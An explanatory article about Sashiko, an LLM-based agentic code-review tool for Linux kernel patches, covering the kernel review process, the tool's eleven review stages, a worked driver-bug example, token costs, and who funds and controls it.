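# Sashiko, the AI code-review tool used in Linux kernel development

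## What is Sashiko, and why did kernel developers want help with review?

Sashiko is an open-source system that uses AI to review proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core part of the operating system that manages a computer's memory, processor time and devices. Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, announced it to other kernel developers on 17 March 2026 in an email titled *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Sashiko reads the changes that developers post on public mailing lists and comments on any bugs it finds. It does not write the changes and cannot merge them into the official source code, because human maintainers decide which changes to merge.

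Sashiko is named after a Japanese style of decorative stitching that reinforces worn cloth or holds patches over tears, according to the project's documentation. Kernel developers also use the word "patch" for a proposed change to the source code. A patch lists the lines to add and remove, below a message explaining what the change does and why, and its author sends it by email. Several related patches sent together are called a patch series. Once a patch enters the recorded history of the source code, it is called a commit, and its message is called the commit message.

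The AI inside Sashiko is a large language model (LLM), a program that reads and produces text, including program code, by predicting what comes next. In a talk covered by Corbet (2025) in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, kernel developer Sasha Levin gave the example that a model will almost certainly continue "the Linux kernel is written in" with "C", and is much less likely to continue with "Rust" or "Python". Because the model works with probabilities, two reviews of the same patch can find different bugs. The model's prompt is the written instructions and background knowledge that people give it. Gushchin calls Sashiko agentic, meaning that the model reviews a patch in several steps and looks up the code it needs as it goes.

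Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and companies usually charge for their models by the token. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch "Sashiko" For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026), a news report from the week of the launch, said that for one patch the model read 1,795,946 tokens and wrote 2,506, or roughly 700 read for each one written. Most of the work in a review is reading, for people as well as models.

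### How a patch reaches Torvalds

Suppose a developer finds a bug in a driver, the code that operates one kind of device. The driver reserves memory, but when a later step fails, it exits without freeing that memory. Each failure loses a little more memory until the machine runs short, but the fix may take two lines.

If an earlier commit introduced the bug, the developer adds a "Fixes:" tag naming that commit to the commit message. The tag helps maintainers of older kernel versions work out which versions need the fix. These tags also identify bugs that got past review, since the commits they name had already gone into the kernel. Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 of these bugs, and by his measurement it found 53% of them.

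The author then emails the patch to the mailing list of the subsystem it changes. A subsystem is a part of the kernel, such as networking or memory management, with its own mailing lists and maintainers. Maintainers are the developers who decide which patches to accept. Many patches also go to the general list, the Linux Kernel Mailing List (LKML). Anyone on these lists may reply with comments, and according to Linux kernel documentation, this early review should reveal any major problems.

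Few patches come through review unchanged. Authors have to make the changes that reviewers ask for or argue against them, and Linux kernel documentation's *Followthrough* warns that those who stay silent will probably not get their patches in. So the driver fix may go through a second version and then a third. Kicinski (2026) calculated in *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* that the average networking series went through 2.24 revisions during the development of Linux 7.0.

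A satisfied reviewer replies with a "Reviewed-by" tag, which goes into the commit message. If the maintainer is also satisfied, they add the patch to the subsystem's tree, its own copy of the kernel source, and sign off on it. The patch then goes into linux-next, a combined tree where developers find out whether everyone's pending work fits together, which it often doesn't at first. On 20 July 2026, linux-next held 7,105 commits that had not yet reached the main kernel. Brown (2026) reported in *-next status as at v7.2-rc4* that a surprisingly large number of builds had failed, all of them fixed by that day.

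Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, handles the last step. He maintains the mainline, the tree from which every official release comes. At the start of each development cycle, he opens a merge window of about two weeks, and maintainers send pull requests asking him to merge the changes they have collected. On 1 November 2026, for instance, the maintainer of the real-time clock code asked Torvalds to merge that subsystem's work for Linux 7.4. The request, which appears in OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases*, included a new driver for the clock in the Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer. In it, the maintainer also acknowledged that several sets of LLM-generated fixes were still waiting for review.

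According to an estimate in the Linux kernel documentation, close to 1,000 changes a day enter the mainline during the merge window. Nobody can read that many patches closely, so Torvalds has to rely on the maintainers, and the careful reading has to happen earlier, on the mailing lists.

### What a reviewer looks for

Reviewers judge both whether a patch is good enough and whether the kernel should have it. Even a flawless patch may add a feature nobody needs or fix a problem in the wrong place. It is easy to decide whether the kernel should have the two-line driver fix, but judging whether the fix is good enough may be harder. Reviewers need to check whether another part of the driver already frees the same block, in which case the fix would free it twice. They also need to check whether one processor could release the memory while another is still using it, and whether the patch's message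 accurately describes the code.

Reviewers can rarely judge a patch from the changed lines alone. For example, a function may be safe to call only while the caller holds a particular lock, which makes other processors wait. That rule may be written in another file or known only to whoever wrote the code, so a reviewer has to know it already or go and find it.

Error paths, the code that runs only when something has gone wrong, are especially troublesome. Ordinary testing seldom reaches them because the earlier steps succeed. The driver leak is in an error path. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer whose subsystem had AI review on every submission before Sashiko's launch, singled out error paths as a place where AI caught many real bugs.

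### What the older automatic checks miss

Kernel developers had automated parts of this work long before LLMs. The simplest tool is checkpatch, a script in the kernel source that checks the text of a patch for coding style violations, missing sign-offs and some constructions that developers have learned to avoid. It runs quickly and takes little compute. *Development tools* (Corbet, 2026) describes how a newer tool, b4, can run checkpatch over a whole patch series with a single keystroke. But checkpatch doesn't analyze what the code does, so it will miss a memory leak in correctly formatted code.

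Static analysers go further. They follow the paths that execution could take through source code, without running it. Smatch, which kernel developers have used for many years, can report a function that takes a lock and fails to release it on one of its exit paths. Linux 7.0 added support for a related check in the Clang compiler, according to *Linux 7.0*, a summary of that release. Developers mark which locks a piece of code requires, and the compiler reports places that break the rule. These tools can only check rules that somebody has written down, either in the analyser or in the kernel's source. Much of what an experienced reviewer knows about a subsystem has never been written down in either place.

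A fuzzer such as syzkaller runs the kernel and feeds it long, partly random sequences of the requests that ordinary programs make, until something crashes or a built-in detector reports an error. This gives strong evidence of a bug because the failure has actually happened, but the evidence usually comes late, since most of this fuzzing runs on code that maintainers have already accepted. A fuzzer also has trouble testing drivers for hardware that the test machine lacks, and it can miss bugs that produce wrong answers without a crash.

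Build bots compile patches for many processor types and combinations of settings, and some also boot the resulting kernel and run tests on it. This catches patches that work on the author's laptop but fail on other systems. Gushchin acknowledged that tricky build failures and performance problems are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code, so Sashiko supplements the build bots rather than replacing them.

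None of these tools can read a commit message, work out what the author meant to do and check whether the code does it. An LLM can at least attempt this because it can read both English and C. The idea came up before Sashiko, at Levin's talk in June 2025. An audience member asked whether LLMs could examine patches before merging, and Levin answered that they could, but that the job would be huge and the models were still too expensive. Nine months later, Google was paying for LLMs to review kernel patches.

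### Why reviewers' time is scarce

The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* reminds impatient authors that most maintainers have day jobs. A small number of maintainers also do much of the work. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, counts the sign-offs that maintainers add to other people's patches. His *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) shows that Kicinski signed off on 991 of these patches in the 70 days of the Linux 6.19 cycle, about 14 a day including weekends, and Mark Brown signed off on 946.

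Reviewing is just as uneven. Kicinski gives each networking developer a score, roughly the number of patches reviewed minus the number posted. For the 7.0 cycle, Kicinski scored 462, and the next four people scored 212, 205, 133 and 78. Developers and whole companies at the other end of the list post far more than they review. Networking is one of the better organised subsystems, so there is little reason to think the rest of the kernel spreads the work more evenly.

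In Linux 7.0, which Torvalds released on 12 April 2026, 54% of the 14,251 commits carried a Reviewed-by tag (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*). Someone may have reviewed the other commits too, since a maintainer who checks a patch while accepting it may add only a sign-off, but many of them have no second reader on record.

The kernel was also gaining an unusual number of new developers. Corbet counted 2,362 developers who contributed to Linux 7.0, 489 of them for the first time. The previous release had 333 newcomers among 2,141 developers, so the number of newcomers rose by 47% in one cycle. The usual figure is about 300, and LWN had counted 262 for Linux 6.15, a year before 7.0. The count for 7.0 was published after Sashiko's launch, but Corbet says the number of newcomers had been growing since Linux 6.14.

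The extra reviewing that newcomers caused is harder to measure. Linux 7.0 contained slightly fewer commits than 6.19, and traffic on the networking list fell by 14.5% over the cycle, partly because of the winter holidays. But counts of merged commits exclude patches that reviewers rejected, and a first patch tends to need more explaining than one from a developer who knows the conventions. Some of that teaching helps with only one release, since 36% of the 5,424 people who first contributed to one of the 5.x kernels, released between 2019 and 2022, never contributed to another.

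Corbet suspected that quite a few of the newcomers were using LLMs to find bugs and write patches they could not have managed alone, though he called this guesswork. Only 31 commits in 7.0 had an "Assisted-by" tag, which discloses help from an AI tool, but many contributors leave the tag out when they should include it. If Corbet is right, LLMs were adding to reviewers' work even as Gushchin offered reviewers an LLM tool.

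Linux 7.2, released in August 2026, was the second-busiest release in the kernel's history, with 16,418 commits from a record 2,652 developers, according to BayLibre, an engineering company that contributes to the kernel. In November Lorenzo Stoakes, a leading reviewer of memory-management code, stepped back from reviewing it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quoted his complaint that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". A week later Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argued in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that the speed of large open-source projects had always been set by review, not by how fast people write code. If they are right, a tool that only helps people write patches faster makes the review queue longer.

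Kicinski's main concern about AI review was that it could discourage human reviewers. Human reviews in networking declined slightly in the first development cycle with AI review on every submission, though he hoped the two were unconnected. Developers discussed Sashiko in person in May 2026 at the Linux Storage, Filesystem, Memory Management and BPF Summit, an annual meeting for people who work on those parts of the kernel (BPF is a mechanism for running small, checked programs inside the kernel).

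## How does Sashiko review a patch?

Sashiko applies each new patch to a copy of the kernel source, then gives an LLM a series of review tasks and tools to search that source. The documentation for version 0.2.5 divides the tasks into eleven stages. The first seven look for problems, the next three try to remove duplicates and false positives, and the last writes the reply.

### Getting the patch and the right source code

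Sashiko's server monitors lore, the public archive of the kernel's mailing lists, and whoever runs the server chooses which lists to follow. It can also read commits from git, the version-control system that developers use for the kernel's source and history, so a developer can run one command to get commits reviewed before posting them. Sashiko also has experimental support for projects that take changes through GitHub or GitLab instead of by email.

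A patch contains only the changed lines and a few lines around them. To see other code, Sashiko needs the version of the kernel that the author was working on, which developers call the base. Suppose the networking developers rewrote a function last week, and a new patch adds a check to it. The patch applies cleanly to the networking tree. In Torvalds's mainline, which doesn't have the rewrite yet, the patch may fail to apply, or it may add the check to the old function, which the author didn't intend. A model reading the result could report a bug that isn't in either tree.

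Some authors prevent this with a "base-commit" line at the end of the patch, which names the commit they started from. The May 2026 patch *coresight: fix resource leaks on path build failure*, for the kernel code that controls Arm's processor-tracing hardware, includes one. Without that line, a tool has to infer the base from other clues, such as the mailing list that received the patch. Sashiko appears to handle this in a separate module, which its package page lists as "baseline".

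Sashiko then applies the patch in a separate working copy. When the review runs on a developer's own machine, the copy is a temporary clone, so the developer's files don't change.

### Prompts and search tools

Some of Sashiko's prompts apply to the whole kernel and others to one subsystem. Kernel developer Chris Mason wrote the first versions of both. The subsystem prompts are meant to supply what maintainers know but the source code doesn't spell out. In his announcement, Gushchin asked for short lists of things to check, especially high-level concepts that are hard to grasp from the code, and warned that long documentation might be counterproductive. A useful entry might state a locking rule, or explain that a function returns an error code where similar ones return a null pointer.

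Some subsystems have good prompts and others have none. SeongJae Park works on DAMON, a part of the kernel that monitors how programs use memory. He found that DAMON had no prompt but was satisfied with Sashiko's reviews anyway. Gushchin replied with a suggestion to read a number of DAMON reviews and look for recurring false positives or missed errors. He said Mason had already done similar work for BPF and several other subsystems by reading people's replies to AI reviews and adjusting the prompts by hand.

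The model doesn't learn from developers' replies. If a developer explains why a finding is wrong, Sashiko may report the same thing on the next patch unless somebody changes the prompts or the model. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, raised this in Kozlowski's email thread *Stop false review statements* (2026). Pinchart was willing to put up with weak reviews from newcomers because newcomers improve with feedback.

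The prompts also contain instructions, such as which tools to use and which other prompts to load. Gushchin wanted to keep these separate from the facts about the kernel. He and Mason were using different models, tools and review procedures, and could barely test each other's setups. Facts about locking rules are useful in any setup, but an instruction to call a particular search tool only works where that tool exists.

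The instructions tell the model to read surrounding code as well as the patch. To see a function, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software inside Sashiko runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. The model may then request a list of the function's callers, then the file containing one of them, and so on until it has enough information to decide whether there is a problem.

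Ian Rogers, who helped the team set up the public service, gave "what locks do the callers of this function hold?" as a typical question. He said most tools of this kind end up relying heavily on grep, a plain text search. Sashiko can also use semcode, which parses the source code, to find a function's callers and compare git branches. Even a parser may not find every caller, because kernel drivers often put their functions in a table that other code calls them through. The function's name then doesn't appear where the call happens.

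Everything the model reads, including related commits and the contents of other files, goes to the company that provides the model. This hardly matters for a patch that is already on a public mailing list, but it could matter to a hardware company that uses Sashiko to check a driver for an unreleased product.

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, estimates how often findings depend on code outside the patch. It used a script to sort 466 findings on memory-management patches by phrases in their text. About 72% were about the submitted changes, 12% about how new code interacted with existing code, and 9% about pre-existing bugs, so about a fifth involved code that the patch's author hadn't changed. The interaction findings were the longest, averaging 103 words compared with 74 for findings about the patch alone, because they have to describe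 the existing behaviour before explaining what goes wrong. The script only sorted findings by subject, so these figures don't show how many were correct.

### The eleven stages

Sashiko's documentation uses the word "concern" for a suspected problem that hasn't yet made it into the final report. In version 0.2.5, the stages are:

1. Main goal. The model works out what the patch is for and looks for flaws in the overall design. It also looks for changes to the interface between the kernel and ordinary programs, since these can break software that people already use.
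2. Implementation. The model compares the code with the commit message. It looks for missing pieces, side effects that the author didn't mention, and calls that break another function's rules.
3. Execution flow. The model follows the C code through its branches, loops and error paths. It may find that the code ignores a failed call, or that a loop runs one time too many (an off-by-one error).
4. Resource management. This stage covers memory leaks, double frees and use-after-free bugs, in which code keeps using memory after giving it back. Timers and queued jobs need particular care because they may run after the object they work on has gone.
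5. Locking. The model looks for deadlocks, in which tasks wait for each other's locks and none can continue. It also looks for violations of the rules of RCU (read-copy-update), a scheme that lets code read shared data without taking a lock. One such violation is freeing an old copy of the data while someone may still be reading it.
6. Security. An out-of-bounds access reads or writes outside the memory set aside for something. In a TOCTOU race, short for "time of check to time of use", the kernel checks a value and something changes it before the kernel uses it. This stage also looks for places where the kernel gives a program memory that still contains old data.
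7. Hardware. For drivers, the model checks the use of registers, the numbered locations through which software controls a device. It checks how the driver shares memory with the device, whether memory operations happen in the required order, and whether the device can be in the state that the code assumes.
8. Merging. The model combines the concerns from the first seven stages, removes duplicates and groups those that overlap.
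9. Conflict resolution. The model compares these concerns with others that it considered and dismissed. Where the two disagree, it goes back to the code, and keeps only the concerns that survive the check.
10. Verification and severity. The model checks the remaining concerns, removes false positives and estimates how serious each problem is.
11. Report. The model writes a polite email that quotes the patch and puts its comments below the relevant lines.

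Sashiko grades each finding as critical, high, medium or low. Gushchin gave memory corruption and panics, where the kernel stops the machine because it can't safely continue, as examples of findings in the top two grades. He was considering using the grades to decide who gets an email, so that maintainers would hear about serious bugs but only the author would hear about typos.

Sashiko 0.1.6 had nine stages, one of which merged duplicate concerns, tried to prove or disprove each concern, and estimated severity. By version 0.2.1, that work had been split into the present stages 8, 9 and 10, and the comparison with dismissed concerns had been added. The descriptions of the first seven stages stayed the same.

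### Why use so many stages?

According to Gushchin, the stages force the model to look at the change from different angles, somewhat as human reviewers do. Telling the model to find all the bugs in a patch would be simpler, but it might find an obvious mistake in the error handling, describe it well and hardly look at the locking. In a separate locking stage, the model can use its limited input for lock definitions and callers, and leave the device registers for later.

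Several passes also give the model more chances to catch a bug. If one reading of a patch has a 40% chance of catching a certain bug, two independent readings have a 64% chance, because the chance that both miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The real improvement is probably smaller, since a model that misinterprets some code in one pass may well do so again in the next.

Unfortunately, false positives accumulate in the same way. If each of seven passes independently raised a mistaken concern on 10% of flawless patches, then 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, of flawless patches would get at least one. I.e., a modest error rate in each stage could make the combined output very annoying to read. (All these percentages are made up for illustration.)

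This is why Sashiko tries to refute concerns near the end. Checking a concern should also be easier than coming up with it. Looking for bugs in a patch could lead almost anywhere in the kernel, but "this return leaves the lock held" is a specific claim, and the model can look for the line that would disprove it. The model may also dismiss real bugs this way. Gushchin thought that Mason's prompts were at first heavily biased towards avoiding false positives and so missed real issues, though he had no hard data on this.

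In Gushchin's tests, the percentage of known bugs that Sashiko found rose from the low 30s to the low 50s over a couple of months. He credited better models, changes to the review protocol and better subsystem prompts, so it's hard to know how much the separate passes help.

When Sashiko reviews a patch in a series, it takes the rest of the series into account and drops problems that a later patch fixes. For example, patch 2 of 5 might add a function that doesn't free some memory, and patch 4 might add the missing line. A review of patch 2 alone would report a problem the author has already fixed. The author may still want to move the fix into patch 2, because kernel developers prefer every commit to work on its own. To find which commit caused a bug, they often have to build and run a kernel from the middle of a series.

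### An invented example

This invented function from a sensor driver changes how often the sensor takes a measurement. The patch adds the two lines marked with a plus sign, and its commit message reads "Return an error if the sensor is suspended."

```c
 static int sensor_set_rate(struct sensor *s, u32 rate)
 {
 	struct sensor_cmd *cmd;
 	int ret;

 	cmd = kzalloc(sizeof(*cmd), GFP_KERNEL);
 	if (!cmd)
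 		return -ENOMEM;

 	mutex_lock(&s->lock);
+	if (s->suspended)
+		return -EBUSY;
 	cmd->rate = rate;
 	ret = sensor_send(s, cmd);
 	mutex_unlock(&s->lock);
 	kfree(cmd);
 	return ret;
 }
```

The function reserves memory for a command (`kzalloc`), takes a lock, sends the command, releases the lock and frees the memory (`kfree`). If the sensor is suspended, the new `return` exits the function before the last two steps, so the memory leaks and the lock stays held.

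In one possible review, the model identifies a sensible aim in stage 1 and finds nothing that should break existing programs. In stage 2, it confirms that the code returns an error when the sensor is suspended, as described in the message. Neither stage finds the bug, because the patch does what the author described.

In stage 3, the model follows the new path and finds that it skips the unlocking. It dismisses the concern, reasoning that the caller may release the lock, as callers of some kernel functions do. It also dismisses a possible problem with very large `rate` values because the caller rejects rates above a maximum.

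In stage 4, the model checks whether the function frees the memory it allocates on every exit path, and reports the leak. In stage 5, it does the same for locks and reports that `s->lock` is still held. In stage 6, it finds that `sensor_send` uses the rate to pick an entry from a table, and raises a concern that a large rate could cause a read past the table's end. Stage 7 produces nothing because the new lines don't touch the device.

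Stage 8 groups the leak with the lock problem because both come from the same `return`. In stage 9, the model resolves two disagreements by looking up the function's only caller. The caller passes the error on without releasing the lock, so the lock concern stands. It does reject large rates, so the model drops the concern about the table.

In stage 10, the model checks the two remaining problems again and grades their severity. Each failed call leaks only a small block of memory, which might count as medium or low. The lock problem is worse because the next attempt to change the rate will hang, waiting for a lock that is never released. Sashiko would probably grade this high. The email from stage 11 would quote the two new lines and explain both problems underneath. The author could fix them by setting `ret` to the error code and jumping to the existing unlock and free lines.

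Smatch might well catch this bug too. It would be much less likely to detect a bug where, for example, the commit message described rejecting changes while the sensor was suspended but the code checked for the wrong state.

### A real review

On 4 June 2026, sashiko-bot, the account that sends Sashiko's reviews, replied to another patch for a leak on an error path. The patch was for a test of live patching, a feature that replaces parts of a running kernel without a restart. If the test module failed to enable its live patch, it exited without releasing an object it had set up. Rui Qi's patch added a call to `kobject_put()`, which gives up one reference to the object. The kernel cleans up the object once no references remain.

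The reply thanked Qi and reported one potential issue, rated high severity, under the heading "Pre-existing issues". It then identified the commit, summarised its purpose in a sentence, and began quoting the patch.

The issue was a use-after-free. The module has entries in sysfs, the set of files through which the kernel shows information about devices and other objects. These entries use the module's memory. A kernel debugging option delays the final clean-up of objects to expose code that works correctly only if clean-up is immediate. According to the review, with that option on, the kernel could unload the module and discard its memory before finishing the clean-up of the entries.

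Qi sent a small fix for a leak, and Sashiko reported a more complicated problem that the patch hadn't caused. The finding may be useful to whoever maintains the test. But according to the review, the bug needs a debugging option and occurs in a test module, so a severity rating of "high" seems rather harsh. The rating makes more sense if it mostly reflects the type of bug, since a use-after-free can corrupt memory.

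Understanding a finding can also take effort. One reviewer of the tracing-hardware patch from May thought it looked good, but saw that Sashiko had reported a problem and tried to work out what sequence of events would cause it. That patch was another attempt to fix leaks on an error path, where it is easy to correct one exit and get another wrong.

### How much the model reads

The review that Conffab reported in March used 1.8 million input tokens and ended with one high-severity finding. The model could not take in that much at once, and Sashiko's example settings for Gemini included an optional limit of 950,000 input tokens, so the total must have come from several requests.

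Much of the input was probably repeated text. An LLM doesn't retain earlier requests, so after each search Sashiko has to resend the conversation so far along with the new result. Suppose a stage begins with 20,000 tokens of prompts and code, and the model makes nine searches that return 2,000 tokens each. The conversation grows to only 38,000 tokens, but the ten requests add up to 290,000. Seven stages like that would use about 2 million tokens, close to the total in the real example. Some companies offer prompt caching, which makes repeated input cheaper, and Sashiko uses it with Anthropic's Claude models.

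With a smaller token budget, the model reads less. For Claude, the documentation for version 0.1.6 suggested a limit of 40,000 input tokens to save money, less than a twentieth of the Gemini figure. Two Sashiko reviews can therefore differ greatly in how much of the kernel the model looked at. Jani Nikula, a kernel developer at Intel, found that the public service often raised good questions while using "a boatload of tokens". Even a bad finding contains an argument that someone can check. But when Sashiko finds nothing wrong, Nikula pointed out, a maintainer can't tell how rigorous the review was.

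The choice of model also matters because Sashiko needs output in a particular format. A developer who posts as asb tried Sashiko's smallest set of test bugs with Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. The early results were promising, but the model sometimes had trouble producing the right format.

### What Sashiko can't find out by reading

None of the eleven stages compiles or runs the kernel, so Sashiko has trouble with the build failures and performance problems that Gushchin mentioned in the announcement. A patch may fail to build because it calls a function that exists only when one of the kernel's thousands of options is on. An extra lock may make no noticeable difference on a laptop but slow down a server with hundreds of processors, and this is hard to predict from the source.

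In the conversation with Rogers, asb suggested that the most helpful reviewer would build the code with and without the patch, then write an input that triggers the suspected bug. The patch's author could run that input instead of judging whether the model's reasoning was right. The approach seems feasible, since Rogers had seen Gemini write a patch and a test, run the test, and add print statements to see what was happening. At the time, Sashiko gave the model only a very limited set of tools, which asb thought was reasonable for keeping an early version focused.

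Even a model that can run code has trouble reviewing hardware drivers unless it also has access to the device. The model can detect that a driver sets a bit in one function and fails to clear it in another, but it can't determine from the driver alone whether that was the right bit to set. The answer is in the manufacturer's specification, which may be confidential. The model's training data may have included that specification, or one for a similar device, but the model could easily get the details wrong. Stage 7 is therefore likely to be better at finding inconsistencies within a driver than mistakes about the device that are consistent throughout the driver.

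A large patch leaves less room for the other code the model needs. At roughly ten tokens per line, a 4,000-line patch would reach the 40,000-token limit on its own, leaving no room for the functions it affects. The Gemini limit is far higher, but a large patch also tends to affect more callers and locks that the model has to look up. Splitting the work into stages helps only partly, because each stage still has to include the patch.

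Sashiko may also be less well equipped to review Rust, which developers now use for some parts of the kernel. Its package page for version 0.2.1 lists a parser for C but none for Rust. The model can still read Rust, but it probably has to rely more on text search to find things such as what calls a function.

Finally, the model may rely on a commit message that is wrong. Stage 2 can catch a "no functional change" message on a patch that plainly changes the code's behavior. It is much less useful for claims that the source code can't confirm or refute, such as that the device needs a ten-millisecond delay or that the author has tested the patch on real hardware. If the model accepts such a claim, it may dismiss a correct concern because the author's explanation sounds reasonable. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, but they may know the author or have the device.

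## Who built Sashiko, who pays for it and who controls its instructions?

Gushchin and his colleagues at Google built the Sashiko software and transferred it to the Linux Foundation. Google pays for the main public service. The networking developers run a second copy, and in August 2026 Meta gave them a budget for AI review. Chris Mason, an engineer at Meta, wrote Sashiko's first prompts. Developers have argued about where the prompts should be kept and who should write them.

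### From a set of prompts to a review service

Mason is best known for creating Btrfs, a Linux filesystem. In autumn 2025 he proposed that kernel developers use LLMs for review, and the BPF developers were early users of his prompts. They were already getting AI reviews by email when Gushchin announced Sashiko, and he planned to offer other subsystems something similar.

The prompts are text files, so they need another program to act on them. A developer opens an AI coding assistant in a copy of the kernel source, tells it to read `review-core.md`, and asks it to review the latest commit closely. NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*, a guide from the networking developers' patch-testing project, says this "classic" mode works well for small and medium patches but recommends a newer mode, which splits up the review, for large ones.

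Mason (2026) emailed the BPF, networking and memory-management lists on 30 January to ask for comments on his latest changes (*AI review prompt updates*). The changes split a review into separate tasks, so the assistant no longer sent the whole patch back to the model at every turn. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Developer Chris Mason's New Initiative* quotes Mason's claim that the new version often used fewer tokens and also caught more bugs. Two weeks later, Kicinski wrote that Mason had significantly reworked the system. It now gathered the relevant code before starting the review instead of fetching it bit by bit, which helped a lot with large submissions.

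Gushchin and his colleagues had meanwhile spent several months on their own system. They wrote Sashiko from scratch in Rust, mostly using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant, so an LLM probably wrote much of its code. Sashiko doesn't need a coding assistant to run, because it sends requests to the model directly.

Gushchin, a software engineer in Google's AI & Infrastructure group, and Eric Brewer, a vice president there, credit Sashiko to that group. Google used the tool internally before its release in March 2026. In an April email to Kicinski, Gushchin recalled a big improvement during that internal use when the team switched from Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

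Mason and Gushchin have never divided the work very neatly. Mason maintains the shared prompts, while Gushchin's team maintains Sashiko's code and its review procedure. But Mason also has a review procedure, the one he was reworking in January, and some subsystems used it without Sashiko. The day after the announcement, Stoakes had to ask whether additions to the prompts should go to Mason's repository, though he guessed that they should.

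### The owner, the payer and the model supplier

The Linux Foundation owns the Sashiko project. The foundation is a non-profit that employs Torvalds and gets much of its money from member companies. Sashiko's code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, change or sell it if they keep the licence text and copyright notices. Contributors sign off on their changes, as kernel developers do, to certify that they have the right to submit the code.

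If Google stopped supporting Sashiko, another organisation could run the same program, but it would need a model and someone to pay for the tokens. Google supplies the Gemini models for the main service at sashiko.dev and pays to run them.

The service launched with Gemini 3.1 Pro and was still running on Gemini at the end of April. At launch, Gushchin's team had tested the software mostly with Gemini Pro and Flash, and only slightly with Claude, Anthropic's model. Sashiko can also work with other models, though asb's trouble with the output of Kimi K2.5 suggests it may not work well with all of them.

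Nobody has published what Sashiko costs to run, but we can make a rough estimate. In May, in the email thread that Kozlowski started about false review statements, one developer put the average review at around 3.5 million tokens. If each of the 14,251 commits in Linux 7.0 had gone through 2.24 versions, as the average networking series did, and Sashiko had reviewed every version once, the total would be about 112 billion tokens for one kernel release. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $112,000. The true cost could be well above or below this, because the estimate leaves out the many patches that never get merged, and prompt caching lowers the cost. Google can easily afford that much, but a volunteer can't, and few subsystems have any budget.

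The developer who gave the 3.5 million figure doubted that models running on people's own machines could do the job, and noted that even a "free" model needs hardware that someone has to buy. Another developer had been trying local models on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. A very small model wrote about 72 tokens a second. A model with 35 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) didn't fit on the card and ran partly on the ordinary processor, but it still gave a "pretty decent" answer within a couple of minutes. That is encouraging for asking one question about a patch, but a full Sashiko review involves far more text, so the same card might need hours for each patch.

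### The networking developers' own instance

The networking developers' earlier AI reviews used Mason's prompts, and by April the developers were also running Sashiko. Kharat (2026), who was working on a network card driver, asked in *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?* which system produced the reviews on the networking list ("netdev") and how contributors could run it themselves. Kicinski replied that Google's Sashiko ran on Gemini and the networking developers' ran on Claude, and that the two "find different things".

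Kicinski had given Gushchin an example a few days earlier. Many devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor, and drivers have to follow strict rules when they set it up. Kicinski said that Gemini easily spots code that breaks these rules, even when it sees little of the surrounding source, while Claude, OpenAI's Codex and a model from Meta all missed such mistakes. This was an offhand observation rather than a test, but Kicinski reads a great many of these reviews. Gushchin agreed that ideally they would run all the best models and combine the results.

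Kicinski similarly told Kharat that Sashiko would ideally run on all three major models, followed by another pass to merge the results. This was too expensive for networking in April.

That had changed by 18 August, when Kicinski sent a message about the state of networking development. Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Network Changes Merged But Developers "Completely Overwhelmed" Due To AI/LLMs* connects the message with the networking changes for Linux 7.3, and a user posting as davidgerard quoted part of it on a social network run by kernel.org. Kicinski wrote that the networking maintainers were overwhelmed, but had secured "sufficient LLM budget and access (thank you Meta!)" to review each patch with multiple frontier models, the most capable ones available. He added that this "eliminates some hallucinations", which are reported problems that have no basis in the code.

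Kicinski thanked Meta for budget and access but didn't name the models, so his words don't support the claim in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) that the budget was for using Meta's own LLMs. Networking had been using Claude in April, and Kicinski wanted several models because each has different strengths, so it would be odd to spend the money on Meta's alone. The safest reading is that Meta supplies money and access to the models, one of which may well be its own, since Kicinski had already compared Meta's model with the others.

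According to the about page on networking's server, Google funds all the computing and tokens for "this particular instance". But the page also describes the instance as reviewing everything sent to LKML and gives test results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fits Google's service much better than a networking one running on Claude. Most likely the text came with the software and nobody edited it. Kicinski's account is better evidence because he helps run the networking instance.

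Using several models can help reviewers find more bugs or filter out hallucinations, but these goals conflict. Suppose Gemini reports a DMA mistake and the other models don't. Keeping everything that any model reports would preserve this finding, along with every model's false positives. Reviewers could instead keep only what two models report independently, but they would then lose the DMA mistake. A sensible compromise is to have one model check another's findings against the code, since a model that wouldn't have found a bug itself may still recognise it when told where to look, although this uses even more tokens.

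Kicinski also wanted LLMs to take over some of the maintainers' busy work: managing the website where maintainers track patches, sending out common complaints about procedure, editing commit messages, and maybe applying patches that already had a Reviewed-by tag from someone the maintainers trust. Replies to davidgerard's post were mostly hostile. One user compared the arrangement to a protection racket, in which the companies responsible for a flood of bad patches offer more AI as the cure. Nobody in the thread showed that Meta's models had written the patches in question. The broader complaint, that networking maintainers now need LLMs to cope with the output of other people's LLMs, is harder to dismiss.

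Another user brought up XZ Utils, a compression tool. Someone who had spent years gaining its maintainer's trust planted a backdoor in it, which was discovered in 2024. If an LLM applied every patch with a tag from a trusted reviewer, an attacker would need to gain the trust of only that reviewer. Maintainers already rely on reviewers they know, so the weakness isn't new, but currently a second person has a chance to notice something strange.

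### Should the prompts live in the kernel tree?

The prompts are in Mason's public repository. Mason would like to move them into the kernel tree, where subsystem developers could maintain them along with the code.

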